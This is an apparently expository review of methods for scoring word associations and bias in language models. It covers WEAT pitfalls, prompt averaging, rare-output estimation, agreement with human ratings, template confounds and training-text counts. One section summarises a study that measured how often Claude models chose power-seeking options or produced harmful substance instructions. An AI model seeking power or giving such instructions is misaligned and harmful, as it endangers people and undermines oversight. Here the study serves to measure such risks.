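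*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) also requires the two groups' scores to be equal and opposite for $d$ to reach its maximum, but the formula doesn't require this. If every male name scores 3 and every female name scores 1, $d$ still reaches its maximum of 2, even though all the names favour career words.

The same paper and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) both prove that a WEAT effect size of zero doesn't rule out bias. If the male names score 0.3 and −0.3 and the female names do too, every name has an association, but the group means are equal and $d$ is zero. False positives are also possible. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that a contrived choice of attribute words can make WEAT classify virtually any word as gender-biased relative to another. That finding concerns embeddings, but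 trying many word lists and reporting only the most striking result could also produce a misleading effect size from probabilities.

RPAM and $d$ both discard absolute sizes, so $d$ can be large even when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose eight career words and eight family words together get a probability of 0.001 after every name. After male names, each career word gets 6.5% of this total and each family word 6%, and after female names the shares are reversed. If these shares hardly vary among names of the same gender, $d$ is close to 2. But the total probability of the career words is 0.00052 after male names and 0.00048 after female names, a difference of four continuations in 100,000.

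### Averaging over prompts

Researchers often score a pair with several prompts and combine the results, because any one prompt may fail to elicit the association. Suppose a word's probability is 0.01 with one prompt and 0.00001 with each of four others. The arithmetic mean is 0.0020, and the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product, is 0.00004. With a cutoff of 0.001, the pair counts as associated under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

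The arithmetic mean is the probability that the model produces the word when it continues one of the five prompts, chosen at random. Here 99.6% of it comes from a single prompt. The geometric mean is high only if the word is reasonably likely after every prompt. Averaging log-probabilities gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, so anyone who does this is using the geometric mean, perhaps without intending to.

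A single bad template can sharply lower the geometric mean. If four templates give 0.01 and the fifth gives 0.000000000001 because of a formatting problem, the arithmetic mean is 0.008 but the geometric mean is 0.0001. The pair again passes the cutoff by one mean and fails by the other, although four of the five templates elicited the word.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, faced a similar choice when they measured how likely a model was to pick a harmful option, such as seeking power, on sets of ten questions. They reported the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. For other purposes they used three further measures, which also separate the possibilities in the five-prompt example:

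- The highest probability for any prompt is 0.01.
- The share of prompts above the cutoff of 0.001 is one in five.
- The chance of seeing the word at least once, if the model continues each prompt once, is about 1%.

The highest value across prompts is the most relevant for judging whether the model has learned an association at all, because the association may appear with only one of the prompts. But the highest value tends to rise as the researcher adds prompts, even for unrelated pairs. If an unrelated pair has a 1% chance of passing the cutoff with any one prompt, and the prompts are independent, it has a 4.9% chance of passing with at least one of five. The control pairs therefore need the same number of prompts for their highest values to be comparable.

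### When log-probabilities are roughly normal

Researchers can assume that a word's log-probabilities over many prompts follow a normal distribution. The mean and standard deviation would then be enough to estimate the share of prompts for which the word's probability exceeds any cutoff. For example, if the base-10 logarithms have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 0.001 lies two standard deviations above the mean, and the word's probability should exceed it for about 2.3% of prompts.

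If small differences in wording each multiply the probability by some factor, log probabilities should be roughly normally distributed across prompts, because the logarithms of the factors add up and the sum of many independent effects tends towards a normal distribution. But this assumption fails near the top of the scale, because no probability can exceed 1 and so no log probability can exceed 0. With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, a normal distribution would put 16% of prompts above that limit. The assumption also fails when some prompts elicit the association and others don't, since the values then form two clusters.

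The usual check for normality is a quantile plot. The researcher sorts the log-probabilities and plots them against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line. The points near the cutoff matter most, because a distribution can look normal in the middle and still have far more extreme values than a normal distribution would. A more direct check is to fit the distribution to half the prompts and predict how many of the other half exceed the cutoff. Neither check is much use with five prompts. Fifty small variations on one template aren't much better, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

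Jones and colleagues tested a version of the normal assumption on prompts meant to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. For each prompt, they measured $p$, the probability of a particular harmful answer, and converted it to the score $-\log(-\log p)$. This score can take any value, so a normal distribution can't imply a probability above 1. They fitted the distribution to the scores of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were too low 72% of the time and were typically off by a factor of about 250.

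Jones and colleagues' own method uses only the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten points and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. The predictions were too low only 34% of the time and were typically off by a factor of about 50. That error is still large, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts were sampled.

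Assuming a normal distribution gave much worse predictions of the share of prompts that would exceed a fixed probability. The typical error was a factor of about 2,000 with 100 prompts and about 11,000 with 1,000 prompts, compared with 6 to 7 for the straight-line method. The predictions from larger samples were for rarer events, so the increase doesn't prove that more data made the method worse, but more data clearly didn't correct for assuming the wrong distribution shape.

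However, the two methods had similar errors on the harmful-option questions when each score summarised ten questions. A normal distribution may therefore be adequate for a typical or averaged score, but it is much less reliable for estimating whether a few unusual prompts would elicit an association that most prompts do not.

### Reading a probability and sampling

If a model's probabilities are available, a researcher can read the probability of a one-token word after running the prompt once. The alternative is to sample many continuations and count how often the word appears. If the word has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. A word with a probability of 0.001 is absent from all of 1,000 samples about 37% of the time.

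A count of zero in $n$ samples sets an upper limit on an answer's probability. The usual 95% limit is the probability at which a count of zero would have only a 5% chance, and for large $n$ it is close to $3/n$. If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability could still be almost 0.003. Lowering the limit to 0.001 takes about 3,000 samples, and lowering it to 0.00001 takes about 300,000. These figures assume that the sampling follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, a common setting, the model always produces its most likely token, so the second most likely token would never appear, however many samples the researcher took.

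Sampling has advantages too. It works even when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, and a count can include every wording of an answer, while a probability read from the model belongs to one string. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence because it took little computation. To check that this hadn't misled them, they also sampled 100 answers to each prompt, or 500 where hits were scarce, counting every answer that contained a key word as a hit. This caught reworded answers but could not detect very small probabilities. Zero hits in 100 samples show only that the probability is below about 3%, and zero hits in 500 show only that it is below about 0.6%.

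### Estimating very rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) try to estimate the frequency of outputs that are too rare to sample. They define this frequency as how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token across random inputs, which differs from the probability of a completion after one prompt. A token with a probability of 0.001 after every input would almost never rank first, so its frequency would be close to zero. A token with a probability of 0.9 after one input in a million and almost zero after the rest would have a frequency of one in a million.

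Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. They measured token frequencies with about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so simple sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

Wu and Hilton's simplest method uses the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, which is zero when the target comes first. The method estimates the gap's mean and standard deviation from ordinary inputs, assumes a normal distribution, and calculates how often the gap should reach zero. In practice, they used a slightly adjusted formula with constants tuned to the known frequencies, but it was still barely better than guessing the same frequency for every token.

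Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors. If the gap has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations away, and the estimated frequency is about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the frequency is nearly ten times as high. The result also depends on the far tail of the distribution being exactly normal, which we can't confirm from a sample of ordinary inputs.

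Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs from a modified distribution that makes the rare output more common, then gives each input that produces the output less weight to compensate. For example, if the modified distribution makes every such input 100,000 times as likely, each one found counts as only 1/100,000 of an input. The method still has to find some of these inputs. ARC, the research centre behind the work, is more interested in methods that extrapolate from a model's internal states, because those could still give an estimate when none are found.

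Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so about 65,000 states yield more than 4 billion combinations. The method did better than the normal distribution but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a method that divides a rare event into several less rare steps. The method simulates a set of internal states and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to ranking first. It then makes varied copies of these states, tightens the cutoff and repeats the process until the target ranks first. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step, so six steps that each keep a tenth of the states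 give an estimate of one in a million. To keep the simulated states realistic, the method draws them from a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution. In tuning experiments, versions that used a normal distribution typically had about five times the error score.

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new way of scoring estimates. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule already penalised underestimates more heavily, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. But the penalty was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted the estimates using the true frequencies, which nobody would have in practice. For a true frequency $q$ and an estimate $p$, Parulekar and Liu's penalty is

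$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between penalties for underestimates and overestimates. When $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and larger values penalize underestimates more. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's rule. When Parulekar and Liu combine the scores for many tokens, they weight them so that the same relative error counts about equally for rare and very rare outputs.

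The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method scored best. At 1.5, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. At 2, the recombination method beat the new one because it tends to overestimate, which avoids the heaviest penalties. The higher setting suits work meant to show that an output practically never occurs, since underestimates are the more serious error there, but it also favors methods that overestimate.

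The comparison is least certain for the rarest outputs. An output with a frequency of one in a billion should occur for only about four of the 4.3 billion reference inputs, so the value treated as true has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu used the same three small models and random inputs as Wu and Hilton, and some of the internal states they simulated may not correspond to any possible text.

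*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query, which is closer to a completion probability. Parulekar and Liu explain that its method alters the model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. The method could help measure associations that a model expresses in whole sentences, which have too many possible wordings for a researcher to add up their probabilities. For a single-token word such as "butter", the researcher can read the probability directly.

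## Tests against human judgements of association

A precise estimate is useful only if the score measures associations. Researchers usually check this by comparing the score with people's associations. Hodel and colleagues made this comparison for RPAM, their candidate-set score, using GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Mistral-7B (7 billion) and its instruction-tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### RPAM's three experiments

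The first experiment used ten associations that psychologists had found with the implicit association test (IAT). In this test, people sort words into categories by pressing keys, and researchers measure how much faster people respond when, for example, flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Three of the ten concern race, three concern gender, and the rest cover age, illness, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. RPAM's effect size was positive for all ten in all three models, so each model's associations were in the same direction as people's.

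The second experiment compared RPAM with similarity ratings that people had deliberately given to 353 pairs of words. The correlation was 0.57 for GPT-2, 0.65 for Mistral-7B and 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that RPAM and people put the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

Hodel and colleagues measured how pleasant a word is by subtracting its mean RPAM score with unpleasant words such as "filth" from its mean score with pleasant words such as "love". For 399 words that college students had rated, the correlation between these measurements and the ratings was about 0.7 in each model. It rose to between 0.77 and 0.79 when each prompt contained five words and its score was compared with their average rating, probably because errors for individual words partly cancel out.

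They also used this score to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. They used equal numbers of each and labelled the higher-scoring half positive. The F1 score, which in this setup equals the share of correct labels, was 71% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. This cutoff relies on knowing that half the sentences are positive, which a researcher with new text usually wouldn't know.

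The third experiment compared RPAM with text that the models generated. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the pleasantness of the 399 words from 1 to 5, with usable answers for all but one, and its ratings correlated with RPAM at 0.73. Mistral-7B labelled the film sentences, and RPAM matched its labels with an F1 of 0.74, after Hodel and colleagues dropped the 5% of sentences for which it gave no clear label. For GPT-2, they used a larger version already fine-tuned on the same collection of reviews, and F1 was 0.92. The fine-tuning had taught the model the distinction that RPAM then measured, so we can infer little about ordinary GPT-2 from this result.

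Much of the 0.73 correlation for pleasantness between RPAM and Mistral-7B-Instruct's own ratings could arise because both resemble human ratings. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, and RPAM's was about 0.70. Two measures with these correlations with human ratings would have a correlation of about 0.62 with each other (0.89 × 0.70) even if they had nothing else in common. With the human ratings held constant, the correlation between RPAM and the model's ratings is only about 0.3. This remaining correlation suggests that RPAM also picks up something particular to this model. The 0.89 also shows that the model's ratings captured more about the pleasantness of words than RPAM did.

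### Template choice and false positives

Hodel and colleagues repeated the word-similarity test with their template for longer phrases:

| Model | Single-word template | Longer-phrase template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct agrees with people best under the first template and worst under the second. The best earlier result on GPT-2 was 0.66, so RPAM does worse than the older method with one template and better with the other. A researcher who tried only one template could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either comparison.

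To make the templates, Hodel and colleagues started with a prompt about antonyms and replaced "antonyms" with "associated". They then tested variations of the prompt on GPT-2, judging them by word-similarity ratings, pleasantness ratings and the ten association tests, the same data they used to evaluate RPAM. The Mistral results are better evidence than the GPT-2 results because they did not use the Mistral models to choose the templates, although the test words were the same. They do not list film reviews among the data used for tuning, so the 71% on film reviews may be the fairest figure for GPT-2.

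The ten association tests can't reveal false positives, because the right answer is always that a difference exists. Hodel and colleagues report F1 scores of 1.0 for RPAM and 0.82 for the best earlier method on GPT-2. These scores therefore depend only on how many of the ten differences each method found. By the usual formula, a method that found seven would score 0.82, and one that found five by chance would score 0.67. One way to look for false positives would be to compare two random halves of the list of flowers.

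The models are also small and old by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Mistral-7B from 2023. Hodel and colleagues checked three more models, the largest being a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In that check, its word-similarity correlation was higher than the small GPT-2's with the single-word template (0.63 against 0.56) but lower with the other template (0.68 against 0.72). These results give little basis for predicting how RPAM would do on a much larger model.

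### Two earlier measures

Researchers had compared models' associations with people's before RPAM. *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) studied how models link social groups with 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerless and powerful or cold and warm. For each of 25 groups, the researchers asked people in the United States to rate the group from 0 to 100 on each pair, according to how American society sees the group rather than their own opinion. Of 247 participants, 133 passed the quality checks, which gave 20 sets of ratings per group.

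The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. Cao and colleagues' sensitivity test (SeT) starts from the idea that two equally low probabilities may not be equally firm. A model has probably seen far fewer sentences about blind people than about men, so a few new examples might be enough to change its predictions about blind people. SeT calculates the smallest change to the model's last layer that would make a trait the most likely word:

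$$\Delta(h, t) = \min_{A'} \lVert A' - A \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (A'h)_t \ge (A'h)_u + 1 \ \text{ for all } u \ne t$$

Here $A$ contains the last layer's weights, $h$ is that layer's input, and $A'h$ gives the logits after the change. The test compares $\Delta$ with its value when the group is hidden too. The smaller the change needed with the group present, the stronger the association.

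If only one other word stands in the trait's way, the solution is simple:

$$\Delta = \frac{(g+1)^2}{2\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

In this formula, $g$ is the other word's logit minus the trait's, which equals the difference between their natural log-probabilities. In this case SeT combines the gap to the most likely token with the size of the internal state. It doesn't use the number of training examples, so it is an assumption that SeT reflects how often the model has seen a group.

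SeT agreed with people slightly better than the other scores did. In RoBERTa, its Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.199, so it put about 60% of pairs in the same order as people did. Of the traits it linked most strongly with each group, 65% were on the side of the scale that people had chosen. A form of PMI had a correlation of 0.175 and the same 65% agreement on traits. In BERT, SeT's correlation was 0.116, too low to rule out chance.

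Cao and colleagues had also chosen their templates by agreement with people, but they used only four of the 25 groups for this and reported the results without those four. SeT's lead over PMI then almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.174 for SeT and 0.173 for PMI. Hodel and colleagues could have made a similar useful check by setting some word pairs aside.

Agreement with human ratings varied widely between groups. SeT's correlation in RoBERTa was 0.70 for elderly people but −0.03 for white people and −0.08 for Mormons. It also depended on the raters. For ratings of men, it was 0.22 with white raters and −0.13 with Black raters, although some rater subgroups must have been very small. Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among raters, since an average of 50 can mean that everyone chose 50 or that half chose 0 and half chose 100.

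Cao and colleagues then looked for traits that a model links with a combination of groups more strongly than with either group alone. Some results look like false positives. Combining "mechanic" with almost any nationality made "trustworthy" stand out, but only because "mechanic" alone had a low score for it and adding a nationality brought the score back to about average.

Two years later, Bao's *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)* used 12 BERT-type models as if they were 12 raters. The test compares, for example, the log-probabilities of "man" and "woman" in the gap in "The ___ works as a nurse". It then compares the result with those for other occupations, so that a general preference for one of the words cancels out. Across 50 occupations, the average score correlated at 0.74 with the actual percentage of male workers. For first names, the correlation with the percentage of males among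 people with each name was 0.81 for 50 names common to both sexes and 0.78 for a list of 3,644. An older test based on word embeddings did better on occupations, at 0.89, and about equally well on names.

Individual models were unreliable raters. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, a single model reached 0.28 for occupations, while the average of all 12 reached 0.82. Bao wants to learn about the society that produced the text, so differences between models are noise that averaging should remove. But someone studying one model can't treat all those differences as noise, because the models may have learned different associations.

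Bao's attitude tests include something close to the control that RPAM's ten tests lack. They compare "like" with "dislike" in sentences such as "I ___ roses", then repeat the comparison with "notice" and "ignore", which differ in how positive they are but don't express an attitude. The table gives the effect sizes next to earlier IAT results from people, and positive values favour the first group. The scales differ, so the directions are easier to compare than the sizes.

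| Comparison | People (IAT) | "like" or "dislike" | "notice" or "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.42 | 0.68 | −0.28 |

The near-zero results for flowers and instruments suggest that not every pair of verbs produces a difference between two groups. The negative results for names help to rule out word frequency as another source of false positives. Bao cites a finding by van Loon and colleagues that word embeddings tend to place common words near positive ones, which could make common names look better liked than they are. If that explained the result for race, European American names should also have favoured "notice", but they did the opposite.

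But "notice" and "ignore" are an imperfect control, because the models may have learned something real about whom people notice, and then the correct effect for names would not be zero. Four comparisons are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate. If any positive effect counted as a detection, the 0.08 for flowers would count, even though it could easily be chance.

### Groups that text leaves unnamed

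Cao and colleagues warn that people who rate "men" may be picturing straight white men, and that text has similar defaults. English-language writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is white. Linguists call the explicit form marked and the default unmarked. A template that names every group therefore produces unusual English for groups that writers usually leave unnamed.

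Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, measured how this might affect tests of bias. They inserted the names of six racial groups into three sets of templates and had models classify each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. They fine-tuned some models for the task and prompted others. Changing the group should not change the answer, so they compared how often the models made errors for each group.

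With one set of templates, most of the fine-tuned models misclassified sentences mentioning white people as negative more often than the average across groups, and all of them misclassified such sentences as positive less often. The errors resembled those for African Americans, and prompting gave a similar pattern in most cases. Kohankhaki and colleagues found the same tendency for heterosexual people and, less consistently, for men. They think it more likely that the templates distorted the measurement than that the models are biased against groups that text usually treats as the default.

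They have not tested that explanation directly, which would probably require training a model from scratch on text that names all groups equally often. It is also possible that texts that explicitly mention white people are more often about racism or conflict. The model would then have learned a real association between the phrase "white people" and negative language, but not necessarily one with white people in general, most of whom appear in text without that label.

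Kohankhaki and colleagues studied classification errors, but the same problem could affect completion probabilities. Suppose a researcher measures PMI by comparing "The white CEO is" with the baseline "The CEO is". If the model already treats an unlabelled CEO as white, adding "white" may hardly change the probability of "wealthy". The PMI would then be near zero even if the model strongly links white CEOs with wealth. RPAM's race tests are probably less affected because they use first names such as "Brad" and "Darnell" instead of group labels, though names also differ in frequency.

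Kohankhaki and colleagues propose, as one remedy, testing "a CEO" and "a white CEO" side by side, or putting a neutral placeholder in place of the group's name. This could help separate the effect of naming any group from that of naming a particular one. But the researcher has to know which group the training text leaves unnamed, and "a CEO" will usually refer to a mixture of people, not only to that group. Another option is to use natural text and learn the group from metadata or from how people identify themselves, so that the sentence doesn't need a label.

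Kohankhaki and colleagues also suggest training models on text from more parts of the world, where different groups are in the majority. They found some signs that newer models are less affected. The rate of wrong "negative" labels differed by 2 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups for Llama-3-8B, compared with 21 for Llama-2-13B. But the improvement was uneven, since Mistral-7B still had a difference of 14 points in wrong "positive" labels.

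### Why agreement with people is indirect evidence

The correlation between a score and human judgements depends on both how well the score measures the model's associations and how closely those associations resemble people's. Let $a$ be the correlation between the score and the model's true associations, and $b$ the correlation between those associations and people's. If the score's errors are unrelated to human judgements, the correlation between the score and those judgements should be about $a \times b$. RPAM's correlation of 0.57 in GPT-2 could therefore mean that RPAM measures the model's associations very well but they only partly resemble people's ($a = 0.95$, $b = 0.60$), or that it measures them only moderately well but they closely resemble people's ($a = 0.60$, $b = 0.95$).

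Tuning the templates on human data makes the result harder to interpret, because it favours templates whose errors happen to match human judgements. The result can therefore exceed $a \times b$.

A model may have associations that most people lack. Someone who has never played a string instrument might see no connection between "violin" and "rosin", while a model trained on text about violins gives the pair a high score. If that score were judged against the person's rating, a correct measurement would count as an error. People also have associations that a model may not learn from text, such as between bananas and yellow. Instruction tuning adds another difference, because a model can avoid a stereotype when asked about it directly and still show it in answers to indirect questions.

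Even when the correlation is fairly high, the model's scores and human ratings can disagree on many individual pairs. If the scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.57, about one in five of the pairs that people rate in the top quarter would fall in the bottom half of the model's scores. At a correlation of 0.78, about 7% still would. Researchers can find these pairs by comparing the scores with human ratings, but the comparison can't show whether the model lacks the association or the score failed to detect it.

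## Tests against the training text

The pretraining text is a more direct check on an association score than human ratings are. If a model gives "rosin" a low probability after "violin", a researcher can count how often the two words occur together in that text. If they often do, the score may have missed an association, and if they never do, the model is more likely to have none.

Most companies keep their training text private, so researchers compare scores with training text using a few open models, such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, which was trained on a collection called the Pile. Both also come with checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training, so a researcher can compare a checkpoint's score with the text the model had processed by then.

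Tracing an association to pretraining requires comparing the model's scores with its training text. Scores, questions and probes are applied to a trained model, so they can show that it has an association but not which text the association came from. Checkpoints narrow down when the association appeared, but researchers still have to examine the text the model was trained on during that period. Even a close match between counts in the text and the model's scores is only a correlation. To show that the text caused the association, researchers have to train a model on different text and see whether the association changes.

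### Counting pairs

The researcher first has to decide how close together two words must be to count as a pair. They might have to appear in the same document, in the same sentence, or in an exact phrase. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for some 10,000 names and terms. They counted a pair whenever both terms appeared in the same training sequence, which is a fixed-length stretch of text that the model processes at once. A long document fills several sequences, so it can contain both words even though the model never processes them together.

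Raw counts favour common words, just as raw probabilities do, and PMI corrects for this in both cases. Suppose that in a collection of a million documents, 1,000 mention "violin", 500 mention "rosin" and 20,000 mention "piano". If 100 documents contain both "violin" and "rosin" and 300 contain both "violin" and "piano", the raw count is higher for "piano". But if the words were unrelated, we would expect only 0.5 documents with "violin" and "rosin", and 20 with "violin" and "piano". The observed counts are 200 times and 15 times as high, which gives a PMI of 7.6 bits for "rosin" and 3.9 bits for "piano".

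### Frequent facts and linear encoding

Merullo and colleagues used their counts to study whether models encode frequent facts in a simpler form. They took 24 kinds of factual relation, such as countries and their capitals, and tested whether a linear formula could stand in for the model's own calculation:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the model's internal state at the subject, say "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final state, from which the model produces the answer "trumpet". Eight examples of the relation determine the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. If the formula captures the relation, a researcher can use it to edit the state for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead. Merullo and colleagues call the share of such edits that succeed "causality".

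How often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together was a better guide to linear encoding than how common either was. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency.

In OLMo-7B, average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, and about 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had a good linear encoding at that point, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the amount of training. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to show that size explains the difference.

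These thresholds describe the average for a whole relation, so they don't predict whether a model has learned a particular pair. They also aren't the minimum a model needs to learn a fact. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text, and causality for that relation was 44%. Yet with five worked examples in the prompt, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time. Anyone using 1,000 co-occurrences as a cutoff would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know these facts.

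This relation was an exception, as few-shot accuracy usually followed causality closely. In the final model, the two were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. Accuracy also rose with co-occurrence (correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-7B).

Merullo and colleagues then tried to estimate from the model how often a term occurred in its training text. They trained one predictor on the log-probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy, and another that also used measures of linear encoding. When predicting the object's frequency, the first was typically off by a factor of about 67, little better than guessing, and the second by a factor of about 8. Neither was clearly better than guessing the average at predicting how often the subject and object occurred together.

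A good association score doesn't have to predict total counts, so this result is weaker evidence against completion probabilities than it seems. If "Boötes" follows a mention of the star Arcturus in 10 of 20 cases, a model that reproduces the text should give it a probability of 0.5, the same as if it followed in 10,000 of 20,000 cases. A rare pair can therefore have a strong association, and you can't tell from its probability that it is rare. The prompts in this test also contained worked examples, so the log-probabilities were not zero-shot scores.

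### From word frequency to longer phrases

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares completion probabilities with the training text more directly. It uses ordinary words in ordinary sentences instead of a list of facts, and covers 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

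The comparison used n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words. The 3-gram probability of "butter" after "bread and" is the share of occurrences of "bread and" that are followed by "butter". The 2-gram probability uses only the preceding word, "and", and the 1-gram probability is how common "butter" is. The test sentences did not occur in the training text, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

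In every model, log-probabilities agreed best with word frequency early in training, then with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest that Michaelov and colleagues tested. A very early checkpoint may therefore give "butter" similar probabilities after "bread and" and "hammer and", because it has learned how common "butter" is but not yet that "bread" makes it more likely.

Michaelov and colleagues next tried to predict each word's log-probability from its frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. When word frequency had the most influence, these three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. Later they explained less, but always at least half. The fit fell furthest in the largest models, which were also starting to do better on benchmark tests, so these models had probably learned patterns that the three measures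 don't capture.

Even after the researchers accounted for 5-grams, the models gave common words more probability than the preceding phrase justified. This supports using PMI or another correction for frequency when measuring associations.

Agreement with 5-grams shows little about links between distant words. In the prompt "She took out her violin and rubbed the bow with", the 5-gram probability of the next word depends only on "rubbed the bow with", so it would be the same if the sentence had mentioned a cello. The language model can use the whole prompt, and "violin" may well make "rosin" more likely.

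### Years and verb tenses

An association between years and verb tenses allows a closer comparison, because researchers can count in the training text almost exactly what they ask the model to predict. After "In 1960 there", English text usually continues with "was" or "were". After a year in the future, "is", "are" or "will" is more likely. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models gave these five words for each year from 1950 to 2050. They recorded the first year in which the present and future forms together were more likely than the past forms. If a model has learned the pattern from its training text, that year should be close to the date when the text ends. Across 13 base models, it was off by 0.85 years on average.

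OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, first on a large body of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and tenses in samples from each. One method counted only the exact phrase, such as "In 1960 there was", and the other counted any sentence that contained "in 1960" and one of the five verbs. They then applied the same rule to the counts as to the models:

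| Source | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models and both sets of counts moved to a later year in the second stage. The mismatch between the models' tense probabilities and the counts for each year was 0.34 to 0.36 for exact phrases and 0.61 to 0.78 for sentences, where a lower value means a closer match. The overall frequency of each tense, regardless of year, matched the models less closely in every comparison.

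The exact phrase fits better, but the models had learned a general link between years and tenses rather than simply memorising the phrase. The same shift from past to present appeared with prompts such as "In the magic show in 2019, there magically", which is unlikely to be common in any training text, and when the verb came before the year, as in "The party was fun in 2019".

The order of the training text mattered here, although it made little difference to the thresholds for facts. This is probably because text from both stages describes Paris as the capital of France, but the stages differ in whether they describe 2022 as past. Since the first stage is much larger, adding the counts from both would give too much weight to the older pattern. A low score can therefore conflict with a high total count because the model learned something else from later text.

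### How the text expresses a link

A passage can contain two words and deny the link between them. "This airplane is not fast" adds one to the count for "airplane" and "fast", just as "Airplanes are fast" does. A passage can also be evidence about a link without containing both words. For example, Mun and colleagues found a sentence in the Pile that describes two kitchen knives as "both blunt and rusted" but doesn't contain the word "sharp".

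*LECAT* sorted passages by how they express a link. Some state it as a general rule, some describe an individual that fits the rule, and some mention an exception. Others give a circumstance that makes the feature more or less likely, such as a broken engine. An AI classifier sorted up to 4,000 excerpts for each of 199 pairs and agreed with a human reader on 83% of a sample.

Mun and colleagues then tested how well Pythia and OLMo 3 models adjust an association to its context. They measured the gap between the scores of the target word and the model's most likely word in several versions of a prompt. For example, "fast" should score higher after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are". It should score about the same after "Red airplanes are", lower after "Airplanes with broken engines are", and lowest after "Slow airplanes are". The pass rate is the share of these comparisons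 in which the scores are in the right order.

PMI in the training text was almost unrelated to the pass rate. In the Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.01. In the larger ones it was between 0.07 and 0.14, and only the largest model's correlation, 0.13, was statistically significant. In OLMo 3, the correlation was −0.08 with 7 billion parameters and 0.09 with 32 billion, and neither was significant.

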